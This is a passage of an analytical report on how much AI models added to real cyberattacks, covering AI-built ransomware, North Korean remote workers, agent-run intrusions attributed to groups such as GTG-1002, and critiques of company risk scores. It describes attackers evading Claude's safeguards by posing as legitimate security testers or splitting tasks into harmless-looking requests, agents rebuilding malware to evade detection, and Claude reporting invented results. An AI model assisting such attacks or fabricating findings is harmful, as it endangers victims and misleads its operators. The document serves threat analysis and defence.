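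A novice may be unable to use a substitute even when one exists. Sophos found many people who had the tools but were still stuck. One had broken into a network but had never deployed ransomware, and asked the forum for a tutorial. Others apparently had working code but did not know how to price it or find buyers. On the more prestigious Russian-language forums, people who ask such questions can expect silence or ridicule. A chatbot will answer such questions without ridicule, and GTG-5004 used Claude for marketing and distribution as well as for the code.

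Affiliate programmes can be hard to enter too. Searchlight Cyber reports that LockBit normally took a deposit of one bitcoin for its standard programme and considered applicants' forum reputation and work for other gangs. A beginner would have struggled to meet those conditions. LockBit dropped most of them for its entry-level programme a month before GTG-5004's first advertisement, and its leader boasted that anyone could start work within five minutes of paying.

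Another weakness of leaked code is that defenders can study it too. Kaspersky's software recognised ransomware from the LockBit builder in an attack immediately after the leak. New code may escape notice for longer, and GTG-5004 offered features that most cheap ransomware lacked. Of the 19 varieties in the Sophos study, only two had advertised features for hindering analysis, and only three could delete Windows backup copies. If GTG-5004's product worked as Anthropic describes, it was better than much of the competition. But Sophos also points out that small firms and individuals may have no security software or may have set it up badly, so a cruder program could have worked just as well against them.

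The seller could probably have found something to sell without AI. Talos and Rapid7 both say that people with very little skill can use the leaked ransomware builders, and studies of criminal forums have found that novices often prefer ready-made scripts. But the product would probably have been cruder and harder to pass off as new, and it is less clear that the seller would have made the effort.

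### Whether the buyers would have done less harm

Anthropic's account of GTG-5004 identifies no buyers or victims, gives no sales figures and describes no attacks. Anthropic writes in the web summary that the packages "were sold" to other criminals. It provides advertisements and prices in the full report, and warns of the "potential for significant financial and operational impacts". Nobody appears to have publicly reported an arrest, a buyer or a victim since.

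The account of GTG-5004 gives no evidence of how much harm AI added, which is what Anthropic's September 2026 report means by uplift. There is no recorded damage for this seller to compare with what a team could do. News coverage can leave a different impression, as when heise's *Threat report* mentions the sale of AI-built ransomware among several cases and concludes that individuals can now cause damage that would otherwise require large teams.

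Even a list of buyers would not show how much harm the ransomware added. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people bought it and each attacked one small firm. Without it, 14 would have bought an equally good product, four would have used a worse one, and two would not have attacked anyone. The ransomware could then have added harm through at most six buyers, although all 20 used software that would not have existed without AI. The probability of necessity for each attack depends on what that buyer would have done without the ransomware, not on whether the seller could program.

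LockBit's entry-level programme gives some idea of what people do with ransomware at this price. In May 2025, someone hacked the programme's control panel and leaked its database, which covered a little over four months. Trellix's *Inside the LockBit's Admin Panel Leak* counts 75 affiliates, 103 victims who had negotiated with them and 18 confirmed payments, worth about $2.3 million in total. One of those payments was around $2 million.

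Results varied widely among people using the same software. The affiliate with the most victims in Trellix's comparison was paid by 57% of them, while two others with nearly as many were paid by 17% and 9%. This suggests that successful extortion depends heavily on choosing targets and negotiating well, not just on having ransomware. RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, similarly attributes the rise of modern ransomware mainly to changes in how criminals did business, such as attacking organisations instead of individuals. It notes that many of the technical elements had already existed for nearly a decade.

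The harm exceeds the ransoms paid, because a firm that refuses to pay may still lose its files. LockBit's programme was also an imperfect substitute for GTG-5004's kit. According to Searchlight Cyber, LockBit withheld the decryption keys from these affiliates, who had to wait for someone senior before they could restore a victim's files. A buyer of the full kit could presumably run the attack alone and keep all the money. Some forum users in the Sophos study preferred standalone ransomware for those reasons.

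GTG-5004's product may therefore have led a few people to attempt attacks they otherwise wouldn't have, or helped some attacks succeed that would have failed with a cruder tool. But free and cheap alternatives were readily available, so most buyers, if there were any, would probably have attacked with something else. This is a guess, since nobody has identified any buyers.

### Other cases in the same report

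Anthropic claims even greater dependence among North Korean workers who used false identities to get remote jobs at Western technology companies. The jobs are meant to fund North Korea's weapons programmes. The company describes the workers' "complete dependency on AI to function in technical roles" and says they seemed unable to write code, fix faults or communicate professionally without Claude.

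The evidence on these workers is fuller than for the ransomware seller. It comes from many accounts, and Anthropic breaks down what the workers used Claude for. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61% of the activity, other programming and scripting 26%, interview preparation 10%, and server-side work 3%. About 80% of the use was consistent with already having a job. These percentages show only that the workers used Claude for their work, as many honest programmers do.

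The workers' questions are better evidence. Anthropic's examples include what a smiley face means and how to check whether a programming language is installed, which a professional engineer should rarely need to ask. But Anthropic's investigators wrote these examples to illustrate their findings, so readers cannot use them to check their judgement.

The scheme is also older than the models, and it originally relied on people who had trained for years at North Korean universities. Even if a new worker could not do a job without Claude, the government might otherwise have given that job to a trained worker and received the salary anyway. AI adds revenue only where it fills jobs that there were too few trained people to do, or lets one person hold several jobs at once.

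Anthropic argues that both have probably happened. It believes that training limited the number of workers the government could send out, and that AI removed this limit. The argument is plausible, and it explains why the substitute would have run out, which nothing in the ransomware case does. But Anthropic does not say how many workers or jobs there were before and after. It cites FBI assessments that the operations bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that total does not isolate AI's contribution.

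The evidence that the Russian-speaking malware developer depended on AI is weaker than it is for the ransomware seller, though there is stronger evidence that the malware was used against victims. Anthropic titles this case "No-code malware development campaign", yet it credits the developer with understanding assembly programming, which is close to the processor level, and how Windows works internally. The developer relied heavily on Claude to turn that knowledge into working code. Someone with this background could probably have written the malware without AI, though more slowly.

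The malware posed as legitimate software such as Zoom. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a website that scans files for malware, within two hours of Claude generating the code. The uploads came from Russia, the UK and Ukraine, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the malware may have been used against victims. Malware developers also upload their own work to online scanners to see which products detect it, so the uploads aren't proof. But if the malware did reach victims, this developer may have added more harm with Claude's help than GTG-5004 did, despite needing that help less.

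Anthropic also describes a North Korean campaign that infects software developers through fake job offers. On 22 October 2024, its operators created four Claude accounts. Automated systems banned two of them immediately, and the operators abandoned the other two without sending any prompts. The operators went on to develop new malware and, according to outside researchers, compromised more than 140 victims. They evidently did this without Claude, although they may have used another model and might have done more damage with Claude as well.

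### Later AI-built ransomware

If AI models had made ransomware easy for beginners by early 2025, more cases like GTG-5004 should have followed. SentinelLABS's *LLMs & Ransomware*, from December 2025, gives some reason to expect them. It argues that models let people of low to medium skill assemble working ransomware by splitting the job into harmless-looking requests, and that newcomers become capable sooner. It also warns that most information about such attacks comes from AI companies, and that a small number of cases is easy to overinterpret. It concludes that AI has made ransomware operations faster but has not transformed them.

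The clearest later examples mostly involve people who were not beginners. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* explains that PromptLock, AI-driven ransomware that the security company ESET found in August 2025, was part of an academic study. In early 2026, IBM analysts investigating a ransomware attack found a remote-control program that an AI model had probably written. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* links the program to an established gang that had carried out several major attacks. The gang used it to keep access to a server for more than a week. The analysts considered the program unspectacular but said AI let attackers develop such tools in a fraction of the time it used to take. The gang already had its own malware, so the case is better evidence that AI speeds up attackers' work than that it gives them new abilities.

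Other attackers have used AI to carry out more of the attack itself. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026) describes a ransomware attack carried out partly by a human and partly by AI, the first of its kind that the security company Bitdefender had investigated. In another 2026 case, which the security company Sysdig named JadePuffer, a model did most of the work of breaking into an organisation's systems and encrypting a database. A human had set up the infrastructure, found the first login details and chosen the victim.

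ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* reports that an engineer at a different security company took JadePuffer as a sign that ransomware no longer requires skill. The attacker's skill is unknown, but the attack was seriously flawed as a way to make money. The victim could not have decrypted the files even after paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note also appears to be one that explanatory articles often use as an example, so the attacker might never have received a payment. A person with no skill might be able to cause this kind of damage, but would find it harder to make money from it.

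Among these later cases, a 15-year-old in Japan perhaps comes closest to being a beginner with a documented victim, though his attack did not involve ransomware. Police arrested him over a November 2025 attack on Bandai Namco Filmworks, according to ABP Live's *AI का गलत इस्तेमाल पड़ा भारी!*. The attack deleted more than 46,000 user accounts, and the company needed more than a month to restore normal service. Investigators said ChatGPT had improved existing code and converted it to a new format. If the original code already worked, he might have been able to delete the accounts without ChatGPT.

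## AI-run intrusions and the companies' own judgements of uplift

The ransomware seller used Claude to write software for other people's attacks, but other attackers have used models to carry out attacks. In this agentic use, the model runs commands and other tools, reads the results and goes on to the next step. Anthropic has argued several times that one person with an AI agent can now do what used to take a team. This is a counterfactual claim, but the company's investigators saw only what happened with the model.

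### The main cases

Anthropic's 2025 threat report, which also described the ransomware seller, opened with an attacker the company calls GTG-2002. The attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude looked for vulnerable systems, collected passwords, moved through victims' networks and helped choose which files to take. It also analysed victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic said such an attack would otherwise have required a team.

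In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. The group chose the targets and built a framework that broke each attack into small tasks for Claude. They told Claude it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the group had to check its results.

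The company's September 2026 report also describes a French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, who attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers that spring. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. The stolen material included party donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records covering people's political opinions. Several AI agents did reconnaissance and checked one another's findings for hours or days with little supervision. The hacktivist then combined the data with tens of millions of rows from older breaches and published a dark web service where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement. Anthropic stresses that one person built the whole service.

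GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic considers consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. It stole the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. A person made each targeting decision. AI agents did much of the other work, and when a security product detected the group's malware, the agents rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic claims mainly that AI made the operation faster.

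The last of the five is GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates. It targeted roughly fifty organisations and took bulk student data from an education technology company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also used Claude in a research programme to examine security products and network equipment for unknown flaws, write code to exploit them and test the code on laboratory copies of the products and equipment. The research continued while the members were away. Anthropic says that shortages of working exploits and of people skilled enough to use them used to limit operations of this kind, and that groups like this have eased both with AI.

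Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. In several of the most serious breaches in its report, a person directed every step of the operation.

### Whether the work would have needed a team

Anthropic writes that the hacktivist, a set of criminals and the Russian operator each ran campaigns that "even just a year ago, would have required many skilled operators". It doesn't estimate how large those teams would have been or how long the campaigns would have taken them, and it names no comparable earlier operation.

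The date is also a problem, because a year before September 2026 Claude Code was already on sale and Anthropic had just published the case of GTG-2002, in which one person using Claude extorted 17 organisations. If the baseline is the AI of a year earlier, Anthropic's own report is evidence against the claim. The company more likely means attackers who had no AI agents, and there is an older record of such attackers to check.

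In 2015, a hacker using the name Phineas Fisher broke into Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments, and published about 400 gigabytes of its files. In a later guide to the attack, Fisher claimed to have worked alone, spent two weeks finding a previously unknown flaw in a network device, and needed about 100 hours in total. Nobody has publicly established who Fisher is, so the claim that one person did this rests on the hacker's own word.

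There is no such doubt about Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer whom a US jury convicted in 2022. In 2019, she wrote a tool that scanned Amazon's cloud service for accounts that customers had set up badly. According to prosecutors, she used it to download data from more than 30 organisations. One was the bank Capital One, where the theft affected more than 100 million people.

One person could therefore break into dozens of organisations before these models existed, and Thompson got into more than GTG-50029 is known to have. But her tool repeatedly exploited the same kind of mistake, while the hacktivist got in by several routes, planted tools to keep access and turned the results into a searchable service, apparently within a few months at most. The claim that this needed a team is weak if it is about the number of victims, but more plausible if it is about doing so many kinds of work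 in a short time.

At Fisher's figure of 100 hours each, the hacktivist's 14 break-ins would have taken roughly 1,400 hours by hand. Anthropic says the campaign ran for a month on stolen access to Claude. One person working full time has about 170 hours in a month, so doing the work by hand in that time would have taken about eight people. But Hacking Team was a company of security specialists and probably harder to break into than a typical think tank, and at least four of the hacktivist's victims were websites breached through a single flaw. If each break-in had taken ten hours, one person could have finished all 14 in the month.

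Even at the higher estimate of 1,400 hours, one person could have done the work in a little over eight months, so the estimate doesn't show that the harm required a team. In that case AI made the harm happen sooner, which matters more if the stolen data was meant to influence an election that year. Without AI, the attacker might also not have tried at all, since few people would spend eight months on this without pay.

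Fisher and Thompson were both highly skilled, so their cases provide little evidence about what a beginner could have done alone. Anthropic presents GTG-50029 as an example of how AI turns "low-level" hacktivists into advanced attackers, but it doesn't describe the hacktivist's earlier work. The hacktivist's custom scanner for finding stolen credentials could be a sign of programming experience, or Claude could have built it too.

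GTG-10007 and GTG-20006 each had more than one member, so a lone attacker without AI is the wrong counterfactual for them. Midnight Blizzard in particular had carried out far larger operations without these models. The US government blames Russian foreign intelligence for the SolarWinds campaign of 2020, in which hackers hid malicious code in an update to widely used software and compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. If Claude now lets the same service do such work with fewer people, the added harm depends on whether the people freed up go after new targets.

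The claim about speed would be easier to test, because investigators could compare how long the Russian group took to replace detected malware before and after it adopted AI. Anthropic publishes no such figures and says only that capable attackers can "at least in theory" get around new detections faster than defenders produce them.

Google has reported a case with clearer timing, from the second quarter of 2026. An attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used AI agents there to steal thousands of other people's credentials. Planning, building and running the campaign took less than six hours, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes the scale and speed as usually associated with larger groups. Automated scanners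 could already collect exposed credentials quickly once somebody had set them up. The agents probably saved time mainly in setup and in fixing faults along the way, which Help Net Security reports they did without help. But nobody has timed a skilled person doing the same job with ordinary scripts.

### Criticism of the GTG-1002 claims

Security researchers questioned the GTG-1002 report as soon as it appeared. Many objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces such as internet addresses and file signatures that let other defenders look for the same attacker. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Kevin Beaumont said the attackers were not inventing anything new. Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that these attackers could get so much reliable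 work out of a model when ordinary users could not.

Anthropic's own account supported some of the scepticism. The company acknowledged that the group had relied heavily on standard, openly available security tools, and it treated Claude's invented results as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It also corrected its initial claim that the attack made thousands of requests per second, changing this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

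Later evidence has weakened Tentler's objection. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the same way of working, and that anyone could download public frameworks that do much the same. The FBI provided outside confirmation in November 2026, warning that attackers had been using one such framework, ARTEX, against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors since at least August, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). This makes it more plausible that a well-resourced group did something similar in 2025, though it can't confirm the figure of 80 to 90%.

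Anthropic also now publishes more technical evidence. Its September 2026 report lists indicators of compromise for several groups, including GTG-20006, and notes that Microsoft published a report in July on one of that group's methods. These indicators help defenders confirm that an attack took place and who was behind it. They can't show how the attackers divided the work between themselves and Claude, because that evidence is in the conversations, which Anthropic keeps.

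Even if the figure of 80 to 90% is exactly right, it measures the model's share of the work in the attack that happened, not uplift. In the invoice fraud, the chatbot wrote every email, but without it the German-speaking accomplice would have written them all. The figure for GTG-1002 also leaves out the work of building the framework, and probably includes some tasks that ordinary tools would have automated anyway. It shows something about how the group ran its campaign, but not what a state hacking group would have done that autumn without Claude.

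### The verdicts of OpenAI and Google

OpenAI reached a much more modest conclusion in October 2025 about hackers using its service. It found no new tactics and no evidence that its models had given attackers novel offensive capabilities. Across its cases, attackers were adding AI to their existing methods. One group, whose work fitted the needs of Chinese intelligence, mainly sought "incremental efficiency" in writing phishing emails and fixing its tools. Its work was not thorough, as it left implausible contact details in its email signatures.

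In one of these cases, OpenAI used public sources as its baseline. It judged that a Russian-speaking malware developer had received nothing he could not have obtained from several of them. As with the fraudster's phishing kit, the availability of other help doesn't show that he would have used it. OpenAI also noted that its models had refused openly malicious requests and had not carried out any part of an attack, and that it could not verify what the attackers did elsewhere.

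OpenAI's 2026 publications have not clearly changed this verdict. When the company introduced its February report, it did not revisit whether AI gives hackers new capabilities. The campaign it exposed in October was a propaganda operation, so it has little bearing on hacking.

Google's view has shifted more, and not always in the same direction. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported in November 2025 that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were using new kinds of AI-enabled malware in live operations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published three months later, was again mostly about productivity gains. It reported that the researchers had not seen state hackers or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". The two statements are compatible, because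 malware can be new in design without making much difference. One new program used Google's model Gemini to write malicious code during the attack, but its developer seemed to have limited technical skill and to still be testing the idea.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. Criminals planned to use the exploit against many targets at once. It could bypass the second step of a login, but only if the attacker already had a valid password. Google alerted the maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

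The researchers inferred AI's role from the code, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. These clues are good evidence that a model helped write the program, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Google's main argument that a model found it is that the flaw was a mistake in the software's logic, which models are good at spotting and conventional scanners tend to miss. But human researchers find such mistakes too. The criminals were also experienced. Google credits them with "a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation" (quoted by The Next Web), and they would probably have attacked somebody that spring even without this exploit. Errors in how they had implemented it would probably have interfered with its use, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

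The same report describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Google says the resulting collection of exploits would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance". This counterfactual claim about the quantity of work is believable, but Google does not say how many of the exploits the group used or how many it would have had without AI.

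By September, Google was describing "a gradual maturation of tradecraft" and had still not seen attackers run fully autonomous operations against real targets. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, summarised the finding as AI layered onto existing methods to make them faster. Google's judgement changed on 16 November, when its Threat Intelligence Group published "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". The report described a system called exploit_agent that found and exploited flaws with no human involved.

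That system studied software updates to work out which flaws they fixed, then attacked websites that had not yet installed the updates. The software's makers therefore already knew about the flaws. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that stolen data was on the same server, but Google did not establish that any of the system's exploits had been used to steal it. Google also did not disclose the number of victims. The finding is important evidence of automation, but it does not show how much harm the system added.

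### How far the verdicts conflict

| Company and date | On novelty | On labour, speed and scale |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | No new tactics or novel offensive capabilities | Incremental efficiency |
| Google, November 2025 | New AI-enabled malware in live operations | Use goes beyond productivity gains |
| Google, February 2026 | No breakthrough capabilities among state hackers | Productivity gains |
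| Google, May 2026 | First zero-day exploit believed to be developed with AI | One group's exploit work impractical without AI |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | No operation depended on an entirely novel technique | One operator can do what took many |
| Google, September 2026 | No fully autonomous operations yet | Mass credential theft in under six hours |
| Google, November 2026 | First exploitation with no human involved, by familiar means | Known weaknesses exploited faster and more widely |

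The companies largely agree that the intrusions use familiar techniques. Anthropic lists stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing as the typical means of attack in its cases, and Google wrote in November that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", as quoted by Help Net Security. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, also said that the methods were the same but that their speed and scale had changed, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*.

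Much of the apparent disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic comes from measuring different things. OpenAI asked whether its models gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere, while Anthropic asked how much labour its models replaced. A model could add nothing by the first measure and a great deal by the second. For example, the invoice fraudster's chatbot writes nothing that a German speaker couldn't, but it lets him reach 2,000 firms in a month. Neither company measured how much more harm victims suffered, although that is how Anthropic defines uplift.

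The two companies' cases also differ in period and kind of use. OpenAI described people who, in 2025, asked a chatbot for pieces of code and text and then used the output themselves. Anthropic's September cases run from December 2025 to August 2026 and mostly involve agents that carried out the attacks. Each company's judgement could be right about its own cases, but OpenAI's is now too old to use as evidence of what AI adds to attacks in late 2026.

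Anthropic and OpenAI do disagree about skill. Anthropic's heading for the trend is "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", which implies that models give unskilled people abilities they lacked. OpenAI found no such effect. Yet few of the attackers in Anthropic's hacking cases are clearly unskilled. One operation appears to belong to a Russian intelligence service. One of the students in GTG-10007 was interviewing for a hacking job at a security company, and Anthropic itself calls some of the criminals "advanced threat actors". Anthropic's best evidence for the heading is that some of those criminals seemed not to understand the networks they broke into. The heading fits the cases less well than the claim that AI saves skilled attackers a great deal of work.

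### New flaws and familiar techniques

Anthropic's statement about novelty is about techniques, so it doesn't contradict the company's own cases involving new flaws. GTG-10007 found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and GTG-50029 used Claude to develop an exploit for a WordPress flaw that nobody had documented. The WordPress flaw was a race condition, an error that an attacker can trigger by making two things happen in the wrong order. Programmers have known about race conditions for decades, so the method of attack was not new even though this flaw was.

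"Novel" can also mean new to the attacker. The ransomware seller's product used well-known methods, but if Anthropic is right, the seller had not previously been able to produce it. Fisher's 2015 attack, by contrast, used a flaw nobody else knew about, and Fisher evidently had the skill to find it unaided.

AI could therefore greatly increase harm without anyone inventing a new kind of attack, if it makes unknown flaws much easier to find. Such a flaw can let an attacker into a system whose owner has installed every update, even when the type of mistake is familiar. Help Net Security reports that Google's figures for zero-day exploits rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 22 in August 2026. The figures do not separate the flaws that attackers found with AI from the rest, and defenders are using AI to look for flaws too.

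Finding possible flaws is also easier than finding usable ones. Anthropic calls the group's dozen or more results in one month "possible" zero-days, though the group confirmed others in its laboratory. After the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, and security researchers had to spend time checking each one. A count of AI-written exploits that included these fakes would greatly overstate what attackers had gained.

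### The publishers' incentives

All three companies have reasons to prefer some findings over others. Anthropic presents itself as concerned about the dangers of AI and has argued for regulation, so evidence that AI is dangerous supports its position. A claim that one person with Claude can replace a team also makes its product look capable. After the GTG-1002 report, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious research so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta published open models, so it had an interest in the matter too.

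But the same reports are embarrassing for Anthropic, because they show that its safeguards failed to prevent serious crimes. Anthropic also has an interest in making its newest products look well protected, and it says it found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. It might have found none because the safeguards work, because attackers found older models good enough, or because it missed some misuse.

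OpenAI benefits from the opposite conclusion about uplift. If its models gave attackers nothing they couldn't find in public, the company bears less blame for what they did. Under OpenAI's own rules, added capability for attackers can also trigger stricter safeguards. Google sells security services and published its November warning alongside a new product, Google AI Threat Defense. Hultquist advised readers to "embrace agentic defense", which Google can supply. In the May case, Google could also report the favourable news that it did not believe the criminals had used Gemini.

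This is a reason to give more weight to findings that do not suit the publisher, though it does not show that any of the verdicts is wrong. Anthropic had little to gain by reporting that Claude invented results for GTG-1002. Google weakened its own warning by adding that the attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. But the claim that an attack would have needed a team suits Anthropic, and the company has not published the data on working hours, skill levels or comparable past attacks that others would need to check it.

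## Scoring and counting hundreds of banned accounts

A study of hundreds of accounts should give a better picture of ordinary misuse than a few notable cases can. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave each account a risk score. The results show in some detail what these users did with Claude. But the study has no comparison group, so neither the counts nor the scores measure uplift.

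### How the accounts became data

The catalogue, ATT&CK, comes from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It lists known attack techniques and groups them under tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network or stealing data. Anthropic's automated systems and investigators had found the accounts. The researchers wrote a summary of each account's activity, picked out the techniques it described and matched them to catalogue entries. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

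That is about 17 observations per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so each observation seems to record that an account used a technique, not how many times. If so, someone who had Claude write one malicious program would count the same as someone who had it write a hundred.

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code to avoid detection | 64.7% |
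| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security software | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate running program | 30.3% |
| Moving between machines inside a network (lateral movement) | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to build tools and make them harder to detect. Only 54 accounts used it for lateral movement, which means moving through a network after breaking in. Some of the other 778 may also have got that far, because an attacker can have a model write the malware and then do the lateral movement by hand. The counts show which jobs people gave to Claude, but not which of those they could have done without it.

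The catalogue also had no entry for an AI agent that links many steps and decides what to do next. Guru and colleagues consider this the most dangerous kind of use. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts did, but received the maximum risk score because of how its operators had automated the work. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version of ATT&CK added AI-enabled techniques, so later studies may be able to count some of this behaviour.

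### The risk score

Anthropic calls its score the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. It runs from 0 to 100 and is the sum of three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points, covers how clear the person's malicious intent is, their technical skill, intelligence about them and their efforts to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability, up to 35 points, covers how far the model is able to enable the requested harm and how risky the interface is. Coding agents and direct software access to the model score highest.
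- Impact, up to 30 points, covers the actual or potential consequences of AI's involvement, as judged by investigators and automated classifiers.

Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole risk zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack that lacks an essential ingredient will fail. Anthropic wanted to know which accounts deserve attention, so it added points instead. Guru and colleagues give the example of someone who has built working malware with Claude but has no known victim. Multiplying by an impact of zero would give that person a score of zero, while addition keeps the points for intent and for the model's help. The researchers acknowledge that, as a result, the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

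The formula doesn't subtract what the person would have achieved without Claude. Two hypothetical accounts show how much the score can differ from uplift.

| | Veteran intruder | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 31 | 14 |
| Vulnerability | 30 | 20 |
| Impact | 24 | 8 |
| ARiES score | 85 | 42 |
| Victims with Claude | 3 | 1 |
| Victims without AI | 3 | 0 |
| Uplift | None | 1 victim |

The veteran has Claude run an attack he would otherwise have run that same week with his own scripts. He scores twice as high as the novice, although Claude added nothing to the harm he did. The novice's clumsy attack on one small firm would not have happened without AI. Multiplying the three parts would not fix this, since the veteran would still score far higher.

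The impact part is meant to cover consequences attributable to AI, so a strict investigator might give the veteran no points for it. He would still score 61, well above the study's average of 46.8. The vulnerability part measures what the model can do for someone, which can be a lot even when that person doesn't need the help.

Skill also raises the score, although skilled attackers may need AI least, as in the earlier worked example of 100 attackers. This is a smaller problem than the missing counterfactual, because skill makes little difference to Anthropic's ranking. When the researchers removed it from the score, the top six accounts stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 hardly changed.

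ARiES may still work well for its intended purpose, which is to help a company with thousands of suspicious accounts decide which to investigate first. The veteran is a sensible choice whether or not he needs Claude. Problems arise when people read the score as a measure of what AI added. Guru and colleagues sometimes do this themselves, as when they describe the highest-scoring accounts as getting the most uplift.

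### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily.

Almost all the accounts rated "medium or higher" were medium. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the American telecoms company's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, includes an analysis of 793 of the accounts Anthropic banned from March 2025 to February 2026. Fewer than 1%, or at most seven, were in the High or Critical tiers. Anthropic's study came out later and covered another month, bringing the total to 832. Even if all 39 additional accounts were High or Critical, those tiers would make up less than 6% of the total. The two publications are therefore consistent, but Anthropic's headline figure describes a move from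 low to medium risk.

The line between low and medium also falls in the middle of the group, so a small change in scores can move many accounts across it. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of eight points, for example, an average increase of less than five points out of 100 would raise the share above the line from 33.5% to 56.1%.

The researchers accept that better detection may have contributed to the increase. It could produce an increase of that size by catching more of the careful, capable attackers who used to escape notice. It could also raise an account's score even if the account's behaviour was no different, because, according to Verizon, Anthropic rates risk partly by how many times its detection systems flag an account.

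Some evidence suggests that behaviour changed too. Between the two halves of the year, the use of Claude to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, and its use for automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Its use for developing malware and other tools fell by 12%, and for phishing by 8.6%. These changes all point towards more use of Claude after a break-in, but they are small, and the median number of techniques stayed at 16. The records are better evidence of a modest shift in what attackers asked for than of a 1.7-fold increase in danger.

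Even if the whole rise came from changes in attackers' behaviour, it would not show that uplift rose, because attackers who used to search networks with their own scripts may have started using Claude for this instead.

### Skill and risk

Guru and colleagues tested whether the riskiest accounts belonged to the most skilled people by comparing each account's skill grade with the rest of its score. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in skill explain only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques an account used was an equally weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.27.

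Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The company concludes that AI can now do technical work inside networks for people who could not have done it themselves.

This is a reasonable explanation, and if it is right, the uplift for those people could be large. If AI were closing the gap between novices and experts, we would expect a weak correlation. But there are no figures for the same kinds of people before they had AI, so it isn't clear that the gap was ever wider. Guru and colleagues say that using 16 techniques "may have signaled" a well-resourced operation five years ago, but they give no data from that time. Someone who downloads a ready-made program for controlling other people's computers also gets many techniques at once, without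 needing to understand them.

The skill grades are also uncertain. Claude assigned them from each person's prompts and use of tools, partly according to how much expertise the work required, which is different from what the person could do alone. The grade may be too high for a novice who pastes in an expert's code, or too low for an expert in a hurry. Such errors, if random, make any measured correlation weaker than the true one.

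The choice of accounts could further weaken the apparent link between skill and danger. Suppose Anthropic tends to notice people who are either highly skilled or asking for something very dangerous. Unskilled people with fairly harmless requests would then rarely enter the sample. The less skilled people in it would mostly have asked for something dangerous, so the link would seem weaker than it is among attackers in general.

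### Verizon's test of rarity

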